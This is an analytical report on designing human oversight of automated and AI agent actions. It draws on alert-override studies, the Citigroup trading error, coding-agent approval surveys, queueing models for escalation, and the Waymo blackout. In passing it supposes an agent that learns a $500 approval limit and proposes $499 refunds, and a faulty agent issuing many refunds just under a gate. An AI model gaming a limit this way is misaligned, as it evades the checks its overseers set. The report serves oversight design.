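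The kind of alert explains part of this spread. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly appropriate, but the share of drug interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. The share was 0% in one intensive care study and 82% in another. The people who checked the overrides agreed closely within each study that reported agreement, with scores of 0.79 to 0.97 out of 1, so the differences between studies must come mostly from their criteria, alerts or patients. The ranges need some caution, because the review gives 27% as the lowest figure for alerts about kidney function even though its own table includes a study that found 12%.

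An assessor needs to know both how often people override warnings and how often they are right to do so. A high override rate doesn't prove that prescribers are careless. In the refund example, 15.4% of flags were correct. If a soft block had the same accuracy, a person with perfect judgement would override 84.6% of its warnings. A low override rate doesn't prove that a system is safe, either. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts. Prescribers at the first override 90% of alerts, and 80% of those overrides are right, which leaves 180 wrong ones. Prescribers at the second override 50% of alerts, but 30% of those overrides are right, which leaves 350 wrong ones.

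Inappropriate overrides appear to harm patients. Five of the 23 studies looked at this, and all five reported more adverse drug effects after such overrides.

One study found a higher override rate than any in the review. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined every drug-allergy alert that prescribers received in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. Prescribers received 101,492 alerts, about 278 a day, and overrode 98.9% of them. Each alert was a soft block with a list of reasons to select from.

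Many of these alerts seem to have been unnecessary. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned a related drug. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it since the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, because these patients presumably tolerated the drug.

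However, prescribers overrode the other alerts just as readily. They overrode 98.8% of alerts when the hospital had no record of the patient receiving the drug before, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. If prescribers were weighing each warning, these figures should probably differ more from the overall rate. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they expect false alarms and often select a meaningless override reason, such as the default option. Masud and colleagues accept that automatic overriding could instead explain their results, which would make it less certain how many alerts the hospital could safely remove.

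This matters for any design that uses a typed or selected reason as a safeguard. The most common reason at the hospital, given for 42.8% of overrides, was that the prescriber would take precautions. An auditor who relied on such reasons would find a careful justification for almost every override but learn little about whether the prescriber had thought about the decision.

The browser study, the warfarin trial and the allergy alerts differed in how accurate the warnings were as well as in how often people saw them, so comparing them doesn't show how much repetition alone leads people to ignore warnings. All of the phishing warnings were correct, while most of the allergy warnings may have been false alarms. Isolating the effect of repetition would take studies that hold accuracy constant.

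### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader on Citigroup's Delta 1 desk in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notices* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the country's banks, describe the incident.

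The tool that could have helped the trader build the order was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly into the desk's order system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684. The trader then checked a field that should have displayed the total value, but its data feed was down and it used a price of minus 1. It therefore displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

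The order consisted of 349 separate stock orders and then met the following controls.

| Time | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 08:56 | Hard blocks on individual stocks | Stopped 58 orders worth $248bn |
| 08:56 | Soft blocks on individual stocks and on the whole basket | The trader overrode them all with one click |
| 08:56 | Final confirmation, with the remaining total of $196bn | The trader clicked "OK" |
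| 08:56 | Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Rejected 7 orders worth $7bn |
| 08:56 | 284 alerts about large orders | The desk on duty did not act |
| 08:56 to 09:10 | Automatic suspension of individual orders | Suspended 242 orders worth $163bn |
| 08:56 to 09:10 | 234 alerts about suspended orders | Software filtered out 226 before they reached a second team |
| 09:10 | Cancellation by the trader | Ended the sale after $1.4bn |

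The hard blocks worked without anyone reading them, and removed 56% of the order's value even though the trader had missed the mistake and was about to approve the order. But their limits, $2 billion or 200 million shares, applied to each stock separately. The 291 orders that got past them averaged about $670 million, more than eleven times the value of the whole basket the trader meant to sell.

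In London, no hard block applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same control in London would have cancelled every order in the basket. London also had a hard block that compared an order with the stock's usual daily trading volume, but it covered only orders that bypassed the trading algorithm. According to the FCA, it would also have stopped the whole basket if it had covered orders sent through the algorithm. Citigroup added both blocks within two weeks and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

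The new $4 billion basket limit would still let through an error that turned $58 million into $3 billion, and a much lower limit would stop some genuine trades. Catching errors in that range depends on soft blocks, which did badly in this case. One had the right scope, applying to any basket above $100 million, but without market data it couldn't calculate the total and displayed only a message that the value "cannot be found".

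That message was one of 711 in a single window, 65 about hard blocks and the rest about soft ones. The window displayed 18 lines at a time, so reading every message would have taken 40 screens, but the trader could override all the soft blocks without scrolling. The final confirmation was much shorter and correctly showed the remaining total, which was about 3,400 times the intended value. The trader approved that as well.

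A prompt response to the alerts could have prevented most of the sales. The trading algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, and the 284 alerts about large orders appeared within six seconds of its start. The trader cancelled the order almost 14 minutes later, after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, an average of about $100 million a minute. If sales had proceeded at a steady pace and someone had responded to the alerts by cancelling within three minutes, Citigroup would have sold roughly $300 million.

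Nobody did so, mostly because of staffing and workload rather than the wording of the alerts. The desk that normally watched the alerts was unstaffed because of scheduled leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. It had handed the monitoring to a desk that usually monitored orders from outside clients. Staff there were busy with clients' questions about the falling market and didn't connect the fall with Citigroup's own order. The second monitoring team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

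The trader found the mistake through a different system, which at 09:07 showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. The trader went back to the order and needed several attempts to cancel it. By then a main index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4%. The incident cost Citigroup $48 million, and the regulators later fined it about £62 million in total.

Automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion (94%) of the original $444 billion. Where the system left the decision to people, they let the rest through until the trader noticed. This strongly supports hard limits on errors that no legitimate order would resemble. The case doesn't show how often soft blocks and alerts fail, because a regulator is unlikely to issue a notice about an order that a trader corrected after a soft block.

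An earlier incident in the PRA's account shows how staff can get around a hard limit while trying to help. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and got the first through. They didn't see the alert about the rejected sale until the auction had closed, so Citigroup bought 2 million shares with no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

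Both rejections were correct under the exchange's rule, and Citigroup would have avoided the loss if staff had left both orders rejected. The monitoring software didn't link the two orders or rank alerts by size, so staff handled them one after another. A designer who adds a hard block should ask what people will do after it stops them, especially if the obvious response is to split the action into smaller ones.

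### Coding agents, automatic approval and interruption

Experienced users of coding agents seem to move away from gates without giving up control. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's usage data, from millions of Claude Code sessions, experienced users allow automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of approving each action, these users watch the work and use a stop control, which is closer to management by exception.

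This could be a sensible change, since someone who follows the whole task may notice a wrong direction that isn't apparent from any single command. But the frequency of interruptions doesn't measure how many harmful actions they prevent. Users may also interrupt more because an agent that runs without prompts leaves them more to correct, or because experienced users set harder tasks. Interruptions don't necessarily concern safety, either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers mainly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they asked.

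The survey covered 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This is worrying because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Awareness of the danger evidently isn't enough to ensure close review, although people who use agents heavily may be more likely both to hear of incidents and to approve quickly.

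The developers reported their own habits, and the sample wasn't representative. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and other doubtful entries. The survey is useful for showing that the same person can take different levels of care over code and over actions, but less useful for estimating how common this is among all developers.

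No controlled comparison of gates and alerts for AI agents seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Such an experiment would give people the same agent and tasks, have some approve actions in advance and others respond to alerts, and count the harmful actions that took effect. Anthropic's test with paid testers compared human approval with an automatic classifier rather than with alerts. The drone experiments did compare management by consent with management by exception, but their results conflicted.

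Designers therefore have to use evidence from other fields, and which field fits best depends on how people will use the agent. The browser study is the nearest match for someone who uses a shopping agent occasionally and sees a rare warning about a suspicious site. A developer who answers prompts all day is more like a hospital prescriber. But prescribers choose the drug themselves and usually know the patient, while a developer may be judging a command that the agent chose for reasons the developer hasn't followed. This could make developers more cautious than prescribers or more willing to defer to the agent, and it isn't possible to tell which from the hospital studies.

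The Citigroup incident is the closest case to an agent that acts faster than people can read. It produced 284 alerts in six seconds, and a reviewer spending ten seconds on each would have needed 47 minutes to read them. A single alert about the total would have been more useful, and a hard block on the total would not have required anyone to read an alert.

The same gap can exist in a much smaller system. If the shop holds every refund above $500 and lets smaller ones through, a faulty agent could issue 1,000 refunds of $400 and pay out $400,000 without reaching the gate. A hard block on the day's total would stop it, as long as the agent can't raise the limit and staff don't respond to the block by processing the remaining refunds in batches.

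## Setting the escalation threshold to the reviewers' capacity

Lowering a trigger's threshold catches more harmful actions, but it also sends reviewers more cases, so cases wait longer. The earlier cost comparison for refunds used a 4.6% chance that the response to an alert comes too late. That would be the chance if the shop had one reviewer and could recall refunds for only 30 minutes. A more sensitive trigger, with nothing else changed, would raise that chance to 56%.

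### From arrivals to waiting time

Suppose the reviewer takes five minutes on average to review a flagged refund, and so can finish 12 an hour. The shop's trigger flags 58.5 of the day's 1,000 actions, or 5.85 an hour over a ten-hour day. The reviewer's utilisation, the share of working time spent on incoming cases, is then 5.85 / 12, or 49%.

Let *λ* be the number of cases that arrive in an hour, *μ* the number a reviewer can finish in an hour, and *ρ* = *λ*/*μ* the utilisation. If *ρ* is 1 or more, the backlog keeps growing. If *ρ* is below 1, the backlog stays finite, but cases still wait because several may arrive close together and some reviews run long.

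By Little's law, the average number of cases in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case spends there. If six refunds arrive an hour and a manager finds two in the queue on average, a refund spends an average of 20 minutes there. The law holds for almost any queue that doesn't grow indefinitely, so a manager can use it to estimate the delay without timing cases.

Predicting the wait for a trigger that isn't yet in use requires stronger assumptions. The standard ones are that cases arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, most reviews are short and a few are very long, with 37% taking longer than the average and 5% taking more than three times the average. The distribution is convenient because the expected time remaining is always five minutes, the average,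 however long a review has already lasted.

A new case therefore finds some average number of cases *L* in front of it, including the one under review, and each needs another 1/*μ* hours. Its average wait *W* is *L*/*μ*. By Little's law, *L* is also *λ*(*W* + 1/*μ*), since each case spends its wait and its review in the system. Putting the two together gives

*W* = *ρ* / (*μ* − *λ*)

For the shop this is 0.4875 / 6.15 hours, or 4.8 minutes. The share of cases that take longer than *t* hours, counting both the wait and the review, is e^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*), so 4.6% of the shop's cases take longer than half an hour.

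### A stricter trigger that catches less

Suppose the shop lowers the threshold, so that the trigger flags 95% of wrong actions instead of 90%, and 10% of harmless ones instead of 5%. Reviewers then receive 108.5 flags a day, or 10.85 an hour. The number of flags nearly doubles, but the wait becomes almost ten times as long.

| Trigger and staff | Flags an hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Over 30 minutes to finish | Wrong actions caught in time, per day |
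|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger, one reviewer | 5.85 | 49% | 4.8 min | 4.6% | 8.6 |
| Stricter trigger, one reviewer | 10.85 | 90% | 47 min | 56% | 4.2 |
| Stricter trigger, two reviewers | 10.85 | 45% | 1.3 min | 0.6% | 9.4 |
| Every action reviewed, nine reviewers | 100 | 93% | 5.7 min | 3.9% | 9.6 |

The last column assumes that the shop uses alerts, that it can recall a refund within 30 minutes, and that reviewers recognise every wrong action they look at. The stricter trigger flags 9.5 wrong actions a day rather than 9, but with one reviewer it leads to fewer than half as many recalls. The stricter trigger would still have scored better on a test that measured only how many wrong actions each trigger flags.

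The 47 minutes is a long-run average. A desk this busy takes more than a ten-hour day to reach its typical backlog, so a reviewer would do better than the table's figure if the queue were empty each morning, but not if it still held cases from the day before.

A designer can also work backwards from the reversal window. If no more than a share *x* of cases may take longer than *t* hours, one reviewer can accept at most

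*λ* = *μ* − ln(1/*x*) / *t*

If at most 5% of cases may take longer than half an hour, the limit is 6 flags an hour, which the original trigger only just meets. If the window is 15 minutes, the limit falls almost to zero, because 5% of reviews last longer than that even when nobody is waiting. At 6 flags an hour, the reviewer has no case to read for half of the time. This spare time keeps the wait short, although it looks wasteful to a manager, and the reviewer can fill it with work that is easy to interrupt, such as auditing a sample of unflagged refunds.

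*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, also connects triggers to staffing. It requires every escalation rule to state its reversal window, and treats escalation as too slow when the average wait exceeds that window. This test is too lenient, because even if the average time to finish a case equalled the window, 37% of cases would be late under the assumptions used here. Besanson's remedies for a slow queue include tightening the trigger so that escalation happens earlier, but the same passage explains that a tighter trigger lengthens the wait. Escalating earlier helps if it gives the reviewer more time before the action, but flagging more actions makes the problem worse.

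Congestion also affects the choice between a gate and an alert. With the stricter trigger, a smaller share of flags is correct (8.8%), but far more responses are late. If a hold still costs $2, the loss above which a gate is cheaper therefore drops from about $280 to about $41. A hold would probably cost more, though, because customers would wait 52 minutes on average instead of 10. If its cost grows in proportion to the wait, the break-even loss is about $217.

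### Several reviewers and uneven cases

When *c* reviewers share one queue, the average wait becomes

*W* = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

where *P* is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. With one reviewer, *P* equals *ρ*, which gives the earlier formula. With two it is 2*ρ*² / (1 + *ρ*), where *ρ* is now *λ*/(*cμ*), and for larger teams a standard formula called Erlang C supplies it.

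If a gate held all 1,000 actions for review, one reviewer would have 36 seconds for each. At five minutes each, the work needs at least nine reviewers. With nine reviewers at 93% utilisation, the average wait stays under six minutes, but with one reviewer at 90% it can reach 47 minutes, because someone in a larger team is more likely to become free soon. A large team may therefore reasonably run at a utilisation that would be too high for one reviewer, provided that any reviewer can take any case.

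The length of reviews matters as well as their number. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for one reviewer or one team that works as a unit:

*W* = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × average review time

Here *v* is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. Exponential review times have a *v* of 1, which gives the same waits as before, 4.8 and 47 minutes. If every review took exactly five minutes, *v* would be zero and both waits would halve.

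A tool that speeds up reviewers can therefore make tasks wait longer. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, people need about an hour to do a task by hand, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes only half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that creates extra work later. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, while *v* rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with the drafts. The drafts shorten the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. These figures are illustrative, but a shop that gives its reviewer an automatic summary of each refund should count the complaints that come back to that reviewer before it concludes that the summary saves time.

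### How a growing queue changes the checking

The table assumes that reviewers spend five minutes on each case however many others are waiting, but they have a strong reason to work faster when the queue is long. If the reviewer facing the stricter trigger took four minutes per case instead of five, the average wait would fall from 47 minutes to about 10, so a short queue can be a sign of hasty work.

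Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can happen even with a perfectly rational reviewer, quite apart from any loss of attention under load. In their model the reviewer glances at an AI draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and decides how long to check it. Checking removes risk at a rate *κ*, with smaller gains as it goes on. An error that gets through costs *K*. Each unit of time spent checking also delays everything else in the queue, at a cost *θ*. The reviewer should check only drafts whose probability of error exceeds

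*θ* / (*κK*)

and should stop checking once the remaining risk has fallen to that level. As the queue grows, *θ* rises, so more drafts pass unread and the rest get less attention.

In one example, risky drafts become more common while everything else stays the same. The extra checking lengthens the queue, and the risk level at which the reviewer starts checking rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 30% chance of error, which the reviewer would have checked before, now goes through unchecked. Utilisation rises only from 50% to 62%, so this can happen even when the reviewer isn't overloaded.

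The model isn't based on data, and real reviewers may not weigh the delay to other cases, especially if nobody measures it. A manager who measures the delay may unintentionally produce the effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners that is consistent with the effect. After promotions that reduced the hours allowed for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

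*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) moves the decision from the reviewer to the escalation trigger. In its model, software escalates a case if the expected loss from handling it automatically is at least the cost of a review plus the cost of the delay that one more case adds to the queue. The delay cost grows with the backlog, so the best threshold rises as the queue lengthens, and the software handles some cases itself that it would escalate if the queue were shorter.

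The threshold should fall, however, when the software becomes less reliable, for instance because customers have started to make a new kind of request. This holds only if the added risk from unreliable software outweighs the added harm from congestion, since unreliable software also fills the queue. Wang and Rachev expect this condition to hold where a missed error does far more harm than a delay, as in fraud or medicine.

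They tested the policy in a simulation of content moderation, with ten cases arriving a minute.

| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold follows the backlog | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold follows backlog and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Adjusting the threshold to the backlog brings nearly all of the saving, and adjusting it to reliability as well cuts severe errors by almost half. But the fixed threshold used for comparison seems to have been a weak baseline. Wang and Rachev write that it built up massive queues, yet its average queue was 0.22 cases. If that figure includes cases under review, as their definition of the queue does, Little's law implies that the fixed threshold escalated fewer than 3% of cases and left the reviewers idle almost all the time. A fixed threshold that used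 the reviewers properly might have done much better. The paper also gives the capacity of five reviewers who each finish 1.2 cases a minute as 7.5 cases a minute, when it should be 6.

A threshold that rises with the backlog can also be exploited, which the model leaves out. Someone who wants a fraudulent refund to go through could first flood the queue with doubtful requests. To guard against this, the shop would need a fixed limit above which refunds go to a person whatever the backlog.

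Wang and Rachev do include a limit of this kind, and it leads to their most useful result. If the cases that must go to a person for safety arrive faster on average than reviewers can finish them, adjusting the threshold won't help. The organisation has to add capacity, accept fewer cases or give up its safety standard. Reviewers who can keep up on average may still respond late. Suppose the shop must review 8 refunds an hour on nine days out of ten, and 20 an hour on the tenth, when the agent is unreliable. The average is 9.2 an hour, which is below the 12 the reviewer can finish. But on the bad day the backlog grows by 8 an hour and reaches 80 by closing time, and clearing it takes 20 working hours once demand returns to normal.

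To protect the quality of review, Naito proposes capping reviewers' time at, say, 100 hours a week for a team and carrying unfinished cases over, so that reviewers never have to rush. The cap doesn't reduce the delay. If 15 flags an hour reach the shop's reviewer, who spends five minutes on each, 30 cases are left after ten hours, and the last will wait two and a half hours. Naito accepts this and argues that a queue is better than a decline in scrutiny, because managers can see a queue and decide whom to admit, whereas the decline would go unnoticed. That is persuasive for patent applications, which can usually wait, but not for refund alerts, because even a careful review can't recover money that has already gone.

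### Remedies and what they cost

A second reviewer cuts the wait under the stricter trigger from 47 minutes to just over one minute, and raises the number of wrong actions caught in time to 9.4 a day. The original trigger with one reviewer catches 8.6, so the second person adds fewer than one a day. At $200 a day, a second reviewer is worth the money only if the average bad refund costs the shop more than about $230. Extra staff may also help only temporarily. Naito calculates that if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, whereas halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time until overload.

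Narrowing the trigger adds nothing to wages. If the shop returns to the original threshold, each day it flags an average of 0.5 fewer wrong actions but makes more than four additional timely recalls. Besanson also suggests telling the agent the rules in advance, so that it attempts fewer actions that need approval, and claims that halving the arrivals at a saturated queue helps more than adding staff. In the shop, halving the arrivals would cut the wait to about four minutes, which is longer than with a second reviewer but probably much cheaper to achieve. The risk of telling the agent the rules is that, if it knows the limit is $500, it may start proposing refunds of $499.

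Priority order keeps the stricter trigger but has the reviewer take the riskiest cases first. If the cases that the original trigger would have flagged go first, they wait about nine minutes on average and the others wait about 92. The overall average is still 47 minutes, since reordering doesn't reduce the work. The longer wait for the others is worth accepting here because the first group contains 9 of the 9.5 flagged wrong actions, but it wouldn't be if the score ranked cases badly.

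The reviewer can also skip alerts whose reversal window has closed. Much of the harm from the stricter trigger comes from time spent on refunds that the shop can no longer recall, while refunds it could still recall wait behind them. If the reviewer drops each case after 30 minutes, only 11% of cases are late instead of 56%, and the stricter trigger catches about 8.5 wrong actions a day in time. The original trigger improves slightly, to 8.8, so it still catches more. Someone should still read the skipped cases at a quieter hour, because a thief who got one refund may ask for another.

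A hard block takes a whole class of cases out of the queue. Suppose 20 of the 108.5 refunds that the stricter trigger flags each day involve cards that customers added the same day. If the shop refuses all such refunds, reviewers receive 18% fewer cases, and the average wait drops by 70%, to 14 minutes. However, honest customers with new cards are also refused, and reviewers can't make exceptions for them.

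With refusal by default, the shop holds each flagged refund and refuses it if nobody has decided in time. Besanson recommends this for any escalation that reviewers can't reach within the reversal window, giving the example of purchase orders of €50,000 or more, which lapse after ten minutes without an answer. If the shop's refunds lapsed after 30 minutes under the stricter trigger, none of the 9.5 flagged wrong refunds would go through, but the shop would also refuse about 11 harmless refunds a day that nobody had finished reading. Under the original trigger, about one harmless refund a day would lapse. Refusal by default is safe only where refusing does little damage, so it would be unsafe for a driverless taxi waiting at a junction.

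### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

All of these calculations assume that cases arise independently. That assumption failed when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, because many Waymo cars reached dark traffic signals at once and their requests for confirmation had the same cause.

The formula can be badly wrong in such a case. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 remote staff each answer one request a minute and the cars normally send 35. The formula gives practically no wait for a team this large. If a blackout raises requests to 90 a minute for an hour, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 1,200, and a car that joins the queue then waits 17 minutes. The day's average utilisation rises only from 50% to 53%, so a manager who planned from daily averages would see almost nothing wrong. Analysts can adjust the single-reviewer formula for irregular arrivals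 by replacing the 1 in (1 + *v*) with a measure of how unevenly cases arrive. The adjusted formula works for ordinary clusters of cases, but not for an hour in which demand exceeds capacity.

Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual volume, and responses slowed. At about 5:55 PM, the company suspended service and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

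Between noon and 11 PM, Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" at junctions or in traffic lanes. It appears to have confused stops with vehicles, since only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, though some cars may have had several and others none.

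Not every stop came from a dark signal, either. Waymo says the count may include cars held up by other drivers, congestion or a stationary vehicle in front. It adds that each stop would have to be examined to tell whether the car needed help. Waymo has an interest in a low figure, but these qualifications follow from how the regulator defines a stop. The number is therefore not a count of requests that went unanswered for two minutes.

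More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the others, and SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals is consistent with this. Even a few stationary cars can do serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services that day. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

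Accounts of what caused the delays differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, on a hearing in March 2026, reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections, and it told the hearing that its system had been overwhelmed. Both could have contributed. If many cars did lose their connection, more staff would not have helped them.

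Soon after the blackout, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now revising them to suit its current scale. The checks had worked in smaller outages. If each car asks for help at the same rate, a fleet ten times as large sends ten times as many requests, so a company has to revisit its threshold as it grows, even if the threshold was right at the start.

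Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the staffing was adequate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, but those figures date from February 2026, two months after the blackout. Judging adequacy would also require knowing how many requests each car sends and how long each answer takes. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity.

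The remedies Waymo has reported mostly reduce or reorder the requests:

- Its staff now get an internal alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that they can respond sooner. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension.
- They can mark an area as blacked out. Cars there receive this information and ask for confirmation less often.
- The company told the hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems and given more training to the staff who answer its emergency hotline.

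Marking the area is the most promising of these because it deals with the common cause. One person's decision about a district can replace hundreds of separate answers about junctions. But marking the area also removes a check when the streets are unusually disorderly, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle dark signals unaided. A person confirmed some of the more than 7,000 crossings that Waymo reported, but the company hasn't said how many.

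Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues for spare capacity instead. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would be expensive for the few hours a year they were needed, but they could also help in an unforeseen emergency that the cars had no preset label for, such as an earthquake.

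Waymo cars contributed to gridlock in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents. He also cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers had not worked as designed. The ABC7 report doesn't link the gridlock to a backlog of requests, so it doesn't show whether the changes made after the blackout would work in another blackout.

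## How repeated prompts and long shifts weaken review

The calculations so far mostly depend on reviewers recognising a bad case when they open it. In a test by Anthropic, people approving a coding agent's commands caught fewer than one in seven of the dangerous ones. Fatigue is the usual explanation for such results, but there are several others, and a break or a second reviewer won't help with all of them.

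### Four reasons a reviewer lets a bad case through

The shop's reviewer might approve a refund to a thief for several reasons. The reviewer may have seen the same prompt fifty times that day and stopped reading it, which is called habituation. Or the reviewer may read the prompt but distrust it because it has so often been a false alarm. Thefts may also be so rare that the reviewer searches less thoroughly and hesitates to call anything a theft. Finally, because the agent is usually right, the reviewer may rely on it too much and take its proposal as evidence that the refund is sound.

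Habituation can set in even if every warning is correct. None of the warnings in the browser study was false, yet people who recognised a warning were less likely to read it in full. Habituation is hard to isolate in ordinary work, because someone who gets more alerts often has more work of every kind. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) therefore distinguished two hypotheses about alert fatigue in clinics: overload from the amount and complexity of work, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Extra staff would relieve overload, but each person could still become desensitised to a recurring alert.

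The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Frequent false alerts led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have indicated a patient's decline, and sometimes to switch alarms off deliberately. A louder sound or a brighter colour won't persuade people who notice an alarm but distrust it, so the trigger needs to be more accurate.

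Distrust of alerts can hide the problem from a manager who asks staff about fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said that staff didn't rely on the record system's alerts and so felt no fatigue from them. That system could score well on a staff fatigue survey even though nobody was heeding its alerts.

The rarity of targets affects people who search without automated help. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes an undercover test in which airport baggage screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. It also draws on a model in which rarity makes people stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before they report a target, without changing their ability to tell targets from harmless items.

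Signal detection theory, the framework behind that model, treats ability and the threshold for reporting as separate quantities. As an invented example, suppose the reviewer's suspicion of harmless refunds and of bad ones follows two normal distributions of equal spread, with averages two standard deviations apart. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should refuse any refund whose suspicion lies more than

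1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

standard deviations above the average for harmless refunds, where *p* is the share of reviewed refunds that are bad. This gives:

| Share of reviewed refunds that are bad | Bad refunds approved | Harmless refunds refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 15.4%, as with the shop's trigger | 44% | 3% |
| 1%, if the reviewer sees every refund | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. The 90% figure assumes that refusing an honest customer is as bad as paying a thief. If missing a theft were 99 times as bad, the best threshold in the last row would return to the midpoint, and the reviewer would approve only 16% of bad refunds. Real reviewers may not follow this formula, but it suggests two remedies that don't involve rest. The shop can tell reviewers how much worse a miss is than a false refusal, and it can use a trigger that makes bad cases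 a larger share of what they review.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators won't monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. A common remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar habit among experienced developers, who treat a coding agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

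When an agent is reliable, reviewers tend to rely on it too much and also to see few bad cases. Separating the effects of over-reliance and rarity would take an experiment that kept the share of bad cases constant and varied only whether reviewers believed that a person or a trusted system had proposed the cases.

### What happens over a long session

The belief that attention fades with time on a task goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock for two hours and report whenever its hand jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than half an hour on a display where very little happens.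 Rules now require breaks every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening and every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical cancer screening.

Most of the later evidence comes from laboratories, where a missed target harms no one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 indexed studies on the subject, but only four took place in real workplaces, and their results conflict. In one, baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and chose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as screeners who worked for 20 minutes.

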